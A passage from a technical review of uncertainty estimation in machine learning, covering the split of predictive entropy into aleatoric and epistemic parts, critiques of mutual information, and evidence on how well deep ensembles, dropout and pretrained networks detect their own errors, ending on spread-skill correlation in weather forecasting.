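where y is the measured value. A larger σ² reduces the penalty for a big error, but the logarithm makes a large σ² costly in itself. The loss is therefore lowest when σ² equals the average squared error on inputs of the same kind. In a test with only 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, networks trained this way gave better uncertainty estimates than the spread among networks that predicted only a single number.

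Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, checked whether the two parts respond to training data as their definitions imply. Their network estimated the distance to every point in a photograph. They expected high aleatoric uncertainty for a picture of a featureless wall, for example, which offers few clues to distance. The ensemble members were 50 passes through the network with dropout on. They trained it on a quarter, a half and all of an outdoor data set with 400 training images:

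| Training data | Typical error (root mean square) | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One quarter | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| One half | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |

When Kendall and Gal trained their network on four times as much data, the epistemic variance fell by almost two thirds, while the aleatoric variance hardly changed. When they gave the network trained on the larger dataset indoor photographs instead, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance stayed low, at 0.461.

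The separation was less clear in Kendall and Gal's classification experiment, where a network labelled every pixel of a street scene. Its epistemic score rose more than eightfold on indoor photographs, but its aleatoric score also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. Kendall and Gal conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar inputs, but only their distance experiment supports this. Later work has raised broader doubts about whether the two scores measure ignorance and ambiguity at all.

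The size of the epistemic part also depends on how an engineer builds the ensemble. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trace the variance of a deep ensemble to two sources of randomness in the starting weights. One affects a network's predictions before training, and the other affects how training changes them. Removing one source significantly changed the variance and could make the ensemble better at recognizing unfamiliar inputs.

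### Generated text

The entropy split also applies in principle to generated text, with each possible text treated as one answer, but there are far too many texts to sum over. A model with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce about 10⁹² different texts of 20 tokens, and computing the probability of each would take a separate pass through the model.

Another difficulty is that different wordings of the same meaning can inflate both parts of the split. Suppose two translation models receive the same German sentence. One gives "The meeting was cancelled" a probability of 0.99 and "The meeting was called off" 0.01, and the other does the reverse. The mutual information is 0.92 bits, as on input B, but both translations are right. A single model that gave each wording a probability of 0.5 would have an entropy of 1 bit, even though the meaning is not in doubt.

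There are too many possible texts to sum over, so Malinin and Gales measure uncertainty token by token. The models they study produce one token at a time, so the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. By the chain rule of entropy, the entropy over whole texts is the sum of the expected entropies at each position. They generate the ensemble's most probable text, compute the predictive entropy and mutual information over the vocabulary at each position, and average each measure along the text so that longer texts don't tend to score higher.

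Averaged over enough randomly drawn texts, this shortcut gives the exact total but not the exact mutual information. The shortcut uses texts drawn from the combined ensemble, while exact mutual information requires texts drawn from each member separately, which takes extra computation. Malinin and Gales therefore propose another disagreement score, reverse mutual information, which can be estimated correctly from the combined ensemble's texts. It is the average divergence from the ensemble's averaged probabilities to those of each member, and it equals the pairwise divergence minus the mutual information (2.33 bits on input B).

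They tested the scores on ensembles of ten translation models and six speech recognition models. To measure error detection, they replaced the model's outputs with reference texts, starting with the most uncertain, and recorded how quickly quality improved. On their scale, a random order gets 0% and a perfect one gets 100%. The score that detected errors best was a simple measure of total uncertainty, the average negative log probability of the tokens in the output. It reached 45.8% on English-to-German translation, compared with 27.3% for mutual information. On clear speech recordings, the figures were 65.9% and 59.0%.

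These results don't show that disagreement is always the weaker signal, because the log probability uses only the tokens in the output, while mutual information uses the whole vocabulary at each position. When Malinin and Gales also computed total uncertainty over the whole vocabulary, it scored 28.1% on English-to-German, almost the same as mutual information, and 25.9% on English-to-French, below the 29.8% for mutual information. The translation figures are also hard to interpret because the quality measure counts words shared with a reference translation, so a good translation in different words can count as a bad one. In speech recognition, each recording has only one correct transcript, which probably explains part of the higher scores there.

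Disagreement was much more useful when the English-to-German models received French sentences. The models often copied the French words into the output with high confidence, so total uncertainty was lower than on ordinary English input. It separated French from English input with an AUROC of only 0.22 or 0.27, depending on the estimate, which is well below chance. Mutual information reached 0.65 and reverse mutual information up to 0.80. Measuring the overlap in words between the members' separate translations gave only 0.47.

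The token-by-token method still treats different wordings of one meaning as different answers. Other methods for language models compare the answers to clarified versions of an ambiguous prompt, or measure how similar two texts are in meaning. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. It counts the differences among one model's repeated answers as aleatoric uncertainty, and any additional difference from other models' answers as epistemic uncertainty.

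## Does the separation measure what it claims to measure?

The average member entropy and the mutual information always add up to the predictive entropy as a matter of arithmetic, but this doesn't prove that the first measures ambiguity and the second measures ignorance. Several groups of researchers have argued that these labels are wrong or hold only under conditions that real ensembles don't meet.

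### Conflict and ignorance

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) listed properties they expect of any measure of ignorance. The table gives four of them for a question with two possible answers.

| Expected property | Does mutual information have it? |
| --- | --- |
| It is zero when all members give the same probabilities | Yes |
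| It is highest when the members' probabilities cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly | No |
| It stays the same when every member's probability shifts by the same amount | No |
| It grows when the members move apart around the same average | Yes, although Wimmer and colleagues say no |

If a very large ensemble's probabilities for one answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Wimmer and colleagues regard this as complete ignorance, because no probability is favoured over any other. The predictive entropy is 1 bit, but the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits count as aleatoric. If half the members instead give a probability of 0 and the other half give 1, the mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit. Yet this second ensemble arguably reflects more knowledge, because it excludes every probability between 0 and 1.

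Mutual information also depends on where the members' probabilities lie. Two members with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 have a mutual information of 0.03 bits, while two with 0.79 and 0.99 have 0.09 bits, although both pairs are 0.20 apart. Wimmer and colleagues illustrate this with probabilities spread evenly from 0.30 to 0.70 and from 0.45 to 0.85. They report 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043, so their example shows only a tiny effect.

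Their claim about the last property in the table appears to be wrong. When members move apart around a fixed average, the predictive entropy stays the same and the average member entropy falls, so mutual information must rise. Their example compares two ensembles with different averages, 0.7 and 0.5.

Wimmer and colleagues accept that mutual information is mathematically sound, but conclude that it measures conflict between members rather than ignorance. This matters less for an error flag than for a theory of ignorance, because the flag relies on conflict anyway. The evenly spread ensemble's low score is also understandable, because learning which member is right would often leave someone with a probability near one half, and so with little more idea of the answer than before.

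Wimmer and colleagues' experiments raise a bigger problem for the aleatoric part. The ambiguity of a photograph doesn't depend on how many other photographs a network has seen, so its measure should stay constant as the training set grows. They trained ensembles of ten networks on between 1% and 100% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average member entropy fell from 0.71 to 0.05, while the mutual information fell from 0.23 to 0.07. The part that is supposed to be irreducible therefore shrank by 93%, more than the reducible part, which shrank by 70%. In Kendall and Gal's test on distances in photographs, the aleatoric part hardly changed with more training data. A likely explanation for the CIFAR-10 result is that each poorly trained network gives vague probabilities, which the formula counts as ambiguity in the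 photograph.

### Several quantities under two names

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces much of the confusion to researchers using the same words for different quantities. They have used "aleatoric" for the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training data, and the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions. They have used "epistemic" for the uncertainty about a model's parameters, the reduction in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring, and mutual information. These quantities coincide in special cases but can otherwise differ widely.

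Mutual information can differ widely from the amount by which more data actually reduces predictive entropy. Suppose a model has seen no tosses of a coin and treats every possible bias as equally likely. Its predictive entropy is 1 bit and its mutual information is 0.28 bits, as in the evenly spread ensemble. After enough tosses, the predictive entropy will be zero if the coin has two heads and 1 bit if the coin is fair. The mutual information before the tosses is 0.28 bits in both cases, because it is the average reduction over all the biases that the model considers possible.

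Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends mutual information as a direct measure of how far additional data could reduce predictive uncertainty, provided only that training responds to new data approximately as Bayesian updating would. In the coin example, which meets this condition exactly, mutual information is right on average over many coins with different biases but can be far off for a single coin. This matters because an error flag has to work on individual inputs.

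*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* suggests why mutual information still works well for choosing training examples. In simple simulations with 1 to 1,000 observations, mutual information estimated how much the next observation would reduce uncertainty about the parameters better than it estimated the long-run reduction in predictive entropy. Someone choosing the next example to label mostly needs the first of these estimates.

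The paper proposes defining uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available decision, calculated from the model's own probabilities. If the loss is the squared error, the uncertainty is the variance. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, it is the entropy. If all that matters is whether the answer is right or wrong, it is one minus the highest averaged probability. The paper warns that all of these measures depend on the model's own probabilities, so a team still needs outside data to learn whether to trust them.

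### The two estimates rise and fall together

If the split worked, some images would have high aleatoric and low epistemic scores, and others the reverse. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, checked this on ImageNet with twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions, including dropout and an ensemble of five networks. They tuned each method on the same type of pretrained network and ran it with five random seeds. They then ranked the test images by each score and compared the two rankings.

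The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

Part of the reason may be that both scores come from the same few probabilities. Members that are all nearly certain of the same answer can't disagree much. Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99 to the right answer on an easy image, and 0.9 and 0.6 on a harder one. The average member entropy rises from 0.05 to 0.72 bits, and the mutual information rises from 0.003 to 0.09 bits.

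Most of the overlap between the aleatoric and epistemic scores appears to come from the estimates rather than the images. Some correlation between ambiguity and ignorance is real, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and networks learn less about them. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the aleatoric score with the disagreement among human annotators. Its correlation with the epistemic score was at most 0.45.

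They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of a single ordinary network and a score measuring how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. But they had tuned the distance score on images artificially corrupted as severely as the test images, and ordinary ensembles overtook it when the corruption was one step stronger.

These results come from two image datasets and from networks trained on plenty of data, which may leave little ignorance to measure. Adding corrupted images should increase ignorance, but it lowered the correlations on ImageNet only slightly.

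### Disagreement can vanish in larger models

Kirsch describes how measured epistemic uncertainty can disappear without any gain in knowledge. He calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse, and it is easiest to see in an ensemble of ensembles.

Suppose training is equally likely to produce a network that gives a digit a 0.99 probability of being a 7 or one that gives it 0.01. The mutual information among many such networks is 0.92 bits. If we divide the networks into random groups of 100 and treat each group's average prediction as one ensemble member, the averages typically lie within 0.05 of 0.5, so the mutual information between groups is only about 0.007 bits. The predictive entropy is still 1 bit, but nearly all of it now counts as aleatoric. The networks within each group still disagree, but someone who sees only the averages can't measure that disagreement.

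Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, comparing them singly and then in groups of up to twelve. As the groups grew, the mutual information on photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen, moved towards zero, and its AUROC for separating house numbers from ordinary test images fell. The drop in AUROC was modest, but Kirsch considers it large enough to wipe out the advantage over simple baselines. Making the groups larger also reduced their number from 24 to two, which would lower the mutual information by itself. In a smaller experiment on a curve with four training points, he kept the number of groups at ten, and disagreement still fell as the groups grew.

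He suspects that a single large network behaves like one of these groups, because its layers combine the contributions of many units. To test this, he trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits, varying the networks' width. Mutual information fell as the networks became wider, although accuracy stayed about the same. It also fell on pictures of clothing, which the networks had not been trained on.

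Kirsch then looked for the hidden disagreement inside the widest type of network. He trained ten masks, each removing some of the weights from the same network, to produce ten smaller networks. Their mutual information was close to that of ten separately trained wide networks. But his procedure rewarded masks for differing from one another, so it may have created some of the disagreement he found. Kirsch writes that the experiments fit his explanation but don't prove it.

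Scores can get smaller without getting worse. In the experiment with digits and clothing, the scores shrank as width increased, but the AUROC for recognizing clothing improved slightly. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so shrinking them all in proportion doesn't change it. A fixed threshold is more sensitive to shrinkage. If a team sets one on a small model and later switches to a larger one, the scores may hardly ever be high enough to raise a flag.

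### The number and origin of the members

Mutual information also depends on ensemble size. Each member pulls the average towards itself, so a small ensemble tends to understate how far its members lie from the average of a large one. Wimmer and colleagues recalculated their CIFAR-10 results for every group of five among their ten networks. With the full training set, the mutual information was 0.059 for five members and 0.071 for ten, a difference of about a fifth. The average member entropy was 0.048 in both cases.

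How an engineer creates the members can matter far more. Wimmer and colleagues compared deep ensembles with the Laplace approximation, which trains one network and then draws members from a bell-shaped distribution around its weights. Both had ten members and were trained on 1% of a dataset of handwritten digits. The epistemic part made up 34% of the total uncertainty for the deep ensemble and 99% for the Laplace approximation, whose total was about fifteen times larger.

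Hamidieh and colleagues use language models of similar size from different developers as ensemble members. They warn that slightly altered copies of one model make poor members because the copies can give the same wrong answer as the original.

Despite this objection, a team can still rank inputs by mutual information if one fixed ensemble scores all of them. Wimmer and colleagues found the same general patterns with five and ten members. But the team can't read a score of 0.07 bits as an amount of ignorance, or compare it with a score from a different ensemble.

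### Proposed replacements

Mutual information compares each member with the ensemble's average, which makes sense if the average is the best description of the truth. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) drops this assumption and compares the members with each other, using the average pairwise divergence. Adding this divergence to the average member entropy gives a new measure of total uncertainty, which is the average penalty (in bits) for relying on one member when another is right. Malinin and Gales had objected that such a total can exceed the maximum possible entropy, but this isn't a problem if the total is a penalty rather than an entropy.

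*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) sets out these comparisons, including the reverse one from the average to each member. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) gives a version of the pairwise measure that leaves out each member's comparison with itself. If members are drawn independently in the same way, the expected value of this version doesn't depend on how many there are, which removes one of the problems above. The paper criticizes the measure because the computation grows with the square of the number of members. But ten members form only 90 ordered pairs, and comparing them takes little computation next to running ten large networks.

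The objection that mutual information measures conflict also applies to pairwise divergence, which is 0.72 bits for the evenly spread ensemble and infinite for the one split between 0 and 1. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes a variant that replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and has an upper limit. For two members, however, this variant is identical to mutual information and so has all the same faults.

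Other replacements give up entropy or probability distributions over models:

- **Variance for each answer.** *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) takes the criticism by Wimmer and colleagues as its starting point and measures uncertainty separately for each possible answer. With variance as the measure, a gap of 0.2 between two members counts the same wherever it lies. The variance is still three times as high for members split between 0 and 1 as for evenly spread ones.
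- **Distance.** The score is how far the members' probabilities would have to move for all members to agree. With an ordinary distance between probabilities, this also ignores a common shift.
- **Credal sets.** A credal set contains every probability that remains plausible, without saying which is more likely. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) compares this approach with the Bayesian one. Epistemic uncertainty can be the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the set covers everything from 0 to 1, as a measure of ignorance should. But a single stray member can widen the set a lot.

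### Which score to use for detecting errors

Someone who wants to detect errors may not need the separation. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* notes that the source of the uncertainty might not matter when a system has to answer regardless.

Mutual information alone would miss the smudged digit, and because it leaves out the aleatoric part, it can even rank two inputs in the wrong order. Suppose both members give their preferred answer a probability of 0.60 on one input, while on another they give it 0.99 and 0.80. If the averaged probabilities are accurate, the answer is wrong 40% of the time on the first input and 10.5% of the time on the second. Yet the mutual information is zero on the first and 0.08 bits on the second, so it ranks the second answer as more likely to be wrong. The predictive entropy ranks them correctly, at 0.97 bits on the first and 0.48 bits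 on the second.

Mucsányi and colleagues found that, for deep ensembles on ImageNet, the epistemic scores were among the worst at predicting which answers were wrong. For one other method, the epistemic scores did as well as total uncertainty. Leaving out the epistemic part can also make error detection worse. Hamidieh and colleagues detected errors better with their total score than with the variation in one language model's answers alone.

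Recognizing unfamiliar inputs is a different task from recognizing wrong answers, because a network may classify a slightly blurred photograph correctly and a sharp but ambiguous one wrongly. On ImageNet, the aleatoric scores were almost always better than the epistemic ones at recognizing corrupted images, even though the epistemic part should have the advantage at this task. Malinin and Gales found that the epistemic part did better when they gave French sentences to their English-to-German models, so a team that expects such inputs has reason to flag high mutual information as well.

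## How well do ensembles of image and text classifiers detect their own errors?

An answer from an ensemble of classifiers may be wrong if its averaged probability is low or if the members disagree. Ensembles often detect errors better than a single member, but most of the evidence suggests that this is because of the averaging rather than the disagreement.

### Why separately trained networks differ

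Training changes a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it fits the training examples. Each setting of the weights is like a position in a landscape, and the loss is the height there. Training starts at a random position and moves downhill. The landscape has many low basins, and *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes the members of a deep ensemble as reliably ending up in different ones.

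Networks with different weights can still make the same predictions. Reordering a network's hidden units, for example, changes its weights but none of its predictions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared both weights and predictions. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and measured the share of test images on which two networks chose different classes. Networks from different random starts disagreed much more often than checkpoints from a single training run.

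Fort and colleagues also created variants of a finished network in four ways, including dropout. Many variants had quite different weights but still gave much the same answers as the original. Less accurate networks disagree more often just because they make more errors, so the researchers divided the disagreement by the error rate. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images and differ on 8% would score 0.8. Networks trained from different starting weights combined high accuracy with high disagreement better than any of the four kinds of variant. The gap was larger for harder image collections and more powerful networks.

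An error flag also needs ensemble members that rarely make the same error. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained networks on handwritten digits, small photographs and satellite images. They counted two networks as in the same basin if the loss stayed low all along the straight line between their weights, and found that networks from the same basin tended to share more mistakes than networks from different basins.

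### The early case for deep ensembles

Random starts also explain why Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse results with bootstrap resampling. Resampling helps learners that would otherwise reach the same solution every time, but neural networks already reach different ones, so it mainly leaves each network with fewer distinct training examples.

On ImageNet, a single network was wrong on 22.2% of the images, an ensemble of five on 19.1% and an ensemble of ten on 18.7%. Five networks thus gave almost 90% of the improvement that ten did, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* reports diminishing returns beyond five. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one.

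Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested networks trained only on digits with pictures of letters. Every answer was wrong, so uncertainty should have been high. The ensemble's predictive entropy on the letters rose as members were added, while dropout still confidently labeled some letters as digits. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested ensembles of ten networks on inputs that differed from the training data. They distorted photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They mainly measured calibration, which is how well a classifier's probabilities match its accuracy. A calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% probability.

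Ovadia and colleagues found that every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as distortion increased, but ensembles usually declined least. Temperature scaling, which uses labelled examples to rescale one network's probabilities, worked well on ordinary photographs and much less well on heavily distorted ones. A Bayesian method did better than ensembles on distorted handwritten digits, and dropout did better on one measure once the researchers had scrambled most of the categories in a collection of advertising data.

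For text, they trained small networks to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics. They then added posts from ten other topics, for which any answer the networks gave would be wrong. When they accepted only answers above a given averaged probability, ensembles balanced accuracy and the number of answers accepted better than any other method.

These tests gave good reason to use ensembles, but they mostly evaluated the averaged probabilities and did not measure separately how much disagreement contributed. Calibration is also different from error detection. A classifier that is right on 80% of images and gives every answer a probability of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities can't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

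### More accurate answers or better-ranked errors

An ensemble can reduce undetected errors by making fewer errors or by better ranking its answers by how likely they are to be wrong. On ImageNet, going from one network to five reduced the errors per 1,000 images from 222 to 191. If the flag from the earlier example still marked 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, this reduction alone would lower the undetected errors from about 89 to 76 per 1,000 images.

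| | One network | Five networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 | 222 | 191 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 89 | 76 |
| Right answers accepted | 700 | 728 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 11.3% | 9.5% |

The error rate among accepted answers falls by almost two percentage points with the same flag. For one network to match this, its flag would have to catch 67% of the errors instead of 60%, with the same share of false alarms.

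Averaging the members' predictions can make the remaining errors harder to detect. It can correct a member's error only if other members favour a different answer, and disagreement would have exposed those errors. The errors on which all members agree remain and make up a larger share of the total. The AUROC for error detection can therefore fall even as the ensemble makes fewer errors.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* describes a method with better ranking but worse overall results. The method, ConfidNet, is added to a classifier and learns to predict how much probability the classifier gives to the right answer. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the highest averaged probability from dropout. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC was better on both datasets. On CIFAR-100,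 dropout's AURC was 67.0 errors per 1,000 accepted answers, compared with 72.7 for ConfidNet.

To test only how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers have to keep the answers fixed and change the score. For a given ensemble, this means comparing how well disagreement and the highest averaged probability separate the same set of answers.

### Does disagreement add anything?

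One common explanation for the success of ensembles is that members agree on familiar inputs, where the training data constrain them, and diverge on unfamiliar ones. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* with ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They measured the variance of the members' probabilities on ordinary test images and on images of the same classes from other collections.

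The variance was higher on the unfamiliar collections, as the explanation predicts. Abe and colleagues then compared only images on which the ensemble members were equally unsure on average. Among these, the variance was almost the same in familiar and unfamiliar collections, with differences that were either a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. Members disagreed more on unfamiliar images because each was less sure, and a single network's probabilities can also show that uncertainty.

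Abe and colleagues also asked whether one larger network could replace an ensemble. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a classifier's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right class and 0 for the others), so lower is better. For every image, an equation like Krogh and Vedelsby's holds:

ensemble's Brier score = members' average Brier score − variance of their probabilities

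The variance here is summed over all classes. Suppose two members give a digit probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 of being a 7, and each assigns the remaining probability to 1. The variance is 0.08. If the digit is a 7, the members' average Brier score is 0.26 and the ensemble's is 0.18. If it is a 1, the scores are 1.06 and 0.98. Averaging improves the score by 0.08 in both cases, so disagreement measures how much averaging helps but not whether the ensemble's answer is right.

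They then compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network that had almost the same Brier score, 0.084 on CIFAR-10. Both improved on a single small network, largely on the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newly collected version of it. Some correlation is inevitable because both improvements are measured from the same small network's score, but the improvements were about as similar as one would expect from two equally good ensembles.

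Ovadia and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They doubled the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer of an image network, and the wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium to strong distortion. But unlike Abe and colleagues, they did not make sure that the single networks performed as well as the ensemble. Extra size therefore doesn't guarantee the ensemble's benefits. The single network must first match the ensemble's performance, which Abe and colleagues concede isn't always straightforward.

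In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) compared disagreement with other scores from the same ensemble. They trained five networks on ImageNet and tested how well each score separated images in 200 of its classes from nine collections of images that belonged to none of those classes. The table gives the AUROC for this task. iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals, and Near-ImageNet contains classes similar to those 200.

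| Score | Mean of nine collections | iNaturalist | Near-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy of one network | 0.860 | 0.896 | 0.782 |
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 0.820 | 0.779 |
| Average member entropy | 0.881 | 0.917 | 0.798 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.882 | 0.911 | 0.797 |

Mutual information, the only pure disagreement score in the table, did worse than the entropy of a single network. Adding it to the average member entropy made almost no difference. This is because mutual information is high only when members are individually confident but disagree, and most foreign images made each member unsure.

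The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information did best. This dataset contains images from classes outside the training set, chosen because a trained network is confident about them. Malinin and Gales saw something similar when their translation models confidently copied French sentences, so disagreement seems most useful for inputs that make single models overconfident.

Xia and Bouganis explain the ensemble's advantage without appealing to disagreement between its members. Each member detects foreign images imperfectly, but the members fail on different images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the failures. This suggests that improving each member's score should also improve the ensemble. They tried an energy score, which uses a network's outputs before they are converted into probabilities. One network with this score reached a mean AUROC of 0.886, slightly better than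 five networks with predictive entropy. Averaging the energy score over five networks gave 0.902.

A score that is good at recognizing images from other collections may still be poor at detecting errors on ordinary images. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* tested a related score, the highest output before conversion into probabilities. This score was among the better ones for images from entirely different collections, but on ordinary CIFAR-100 images its AURC was 87.6 errors per 1,000 accepted answers, compared with 70.2 for the highest probability.

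### Comparison with a single network's probability

The same benchmark used six image collections to compare dropout scores, computed from 50 passes per image, with the highest probability from a single pass. The table gives the AURC, as errors per 1,000 accepted answers, for small convolutional networks on ordinary test images.

| Images | Highest probability, one pass | Highest probability, average of 50 passes | Mutual information of 50 passes |
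| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wild animals (iWildCam) | 62.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| Objects and animals (BREEDS) | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.19 |
| Tissue samples (CAMELYON) | 10.1 | 6.93 | 7.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.71 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.91 |

Averaging the passes gave a lower AURC than a single pass on all six collections, although part of that gain may come from higher accuracy. The last two columns come from the same 50 passes, so the difference between them should reflect ranking alone. Mutual information ranked the errors worse than the averaged probability on all six. It was also worse than a single pass on three collections and equal to a single pass on BREEDS.

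Mutual information, the disagreement score, did somewhat better on artificially corrupted images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its AURC was 88.2, which was better than the 93.0 for a single pass but worse than the 81.4 for the other dropout score, the averaged probability.

Dropout passes disagree less than separately trained networks, so this comparison could underrate disagreement in a deep ensemble. But disagreement also did poorly when Mucsányi and colleagues tested a deep ensemble on ImageNet.

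### Pretrained networks

Engineers now often start from a pretrained network. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* included one, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it classified 91.6% of images correctly, compared with 73.3% for a small convolutional network. When the highest class probability was the confidence score, the AUROC rose only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the AURC fell from 77 to 14 errors per 1,000 accepted answers, mostly because the transformer made fewer errors.

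Higher accuracy doesn't always outweigh worse ranking. On house numbers, the transformer was more accurate than the small network (97.3% vs. 96.1%), but its AUROC was lower (0.88 vs. 0.93), so its AURC was slightly worse (5.5 vs. 4.9).

A very accurate classifier also leaves little for an ensemble to improve. On CIFAR-10, averaging 50 dropout passes of the transformer reduced the AURC from 0.95 to 0.86. This 9% relative improvement amounts to about one fewer error per 10,000 accepted answers. Mutual information scored 0.87, almost the same as the averaged probability.

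Rounding can distort comparisons between confidence and disagreement. When a network's highest probability is very close to 1, it can round to exactly 1, and confidence can no longer rank those answers. On CIFAR-10, the transformer gave the same answers at every precision, but its AUROC was 0.95 when the benchmark computed probabilities with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with the usual 32 bits and 0.69 with 16 bits. A researcher who compares an ensemble with a single network's rounded probabilities may therefore credit the ensemble with an advantage that comes from rounding.

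### Cheaper ensembles

Dropout still takes many passes per image, and its effect varies a lot. For the pretrained transformer, it improved the AURC on five of the six ordinary test sets, but on the wild animal photographs the AURC rose from 86 to 113 errors per 1,000 accepted answers. The increases were proportionally larger when the test images differed from the training images. The AURC rose from 62.5 to 304 on tissue samples from a hospital outside the training data, and from 9.8 to 18.2 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The AURC combines accuracy and ranking, so these figures don't show which worsened more.

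Another way to save computation is to have the members share most of their layers, often called a trunk, and differ only near the output. Ovadia and colleagues tested an extreme version, with dropout only before the last layer. This version was less uncertain on unfamiliar inputs than dropout throughout the network. On distorted photographs, it did worse than an ordinary single network, and on newsgroup posts it gave more confident wrong answers. The shared layers process each input identically for every member, so a mistake there affects all of them.

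Abe and colleagues tested two other designs that combine several members in one network, BatchEnsemble and MIMO, as well as dropout. Neither these methods nor full deep ensembles were more accurate on unfamiliar images than their accuracy on familiar images would predict.

Some methods that use less compute than full ensembles do well on particular tasks. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) sorted telescope detections into real events and image artefacts. Their training method already used two networks, so they built a low-compute hybrid on that pair. Its calibration was competitive with ensembles that use much more compute, although good calibration alone doesn't show that it can pick out individual errors.

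Engineers can build an ensemble of language models without pretraining each member separately, by fine-tuning one pretrained model several times. In low-rank fine-tuning, each member adds a small set of trained weights to the same frozen model, so several members need little more storage than one. But the shared starting point may limit how much the members differ. Hepburn and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which two networks trained further from the same pretrained weights ended up in the same basin of the loss landscape. If low-rank members behave similarly, they will probably share more errors than separately pretrained models.

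## What does the spread of numerical predictions say about the size of the error?

A numerical prediction is almost never exactly right, so an error flag for numbers has to pick out large errors rather than wrong answers. Weather forecasters have compared spread with error for decades. They run a forecast several times from slightly different estimates of the current weather, because small differences at the start can grow into large ones within days. They use the average of the runs as the forecast and the standard deviation as the spread.

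In a perfect ensemble, the truth behaves like one more member, so the average spread roughly equals the typical error. For the spread to flag errors, forecasts with a wide spread must also have larger errors than forecasts with a narrow one, which forecasters call the spread-skill relation. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) checks both properties by comparing average spread with average error and correlating spread with error across forecasts.

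### Why the correlation stays below 0.8

Suppose an ensemble predicts tomorrow's temperature with a spread of 2°C, and the error does follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2°C. The error will be smaller than 0.2°C in 8% of such cases and larger than 3.9°C in 5%. The Glossary of Meteorology entry *Spread skill correlation* explains that spread estimates the expected error, not the error in an individual case, so the correlation between spread and error can be low even for a perfect model.

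The highest possible correlation follows from a short calculation. Let σ be the spread in one case and write the error as σZ, where Z comes from a standard normal distribution and doesn't depend on σ. The average of |Z| is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the average of Z² is 1. Let A be the average of σ over all cases and B the average of σ². Then:

- The variance of the spread is B − A².
- The variance of the absolute error is B − (2/π)A².
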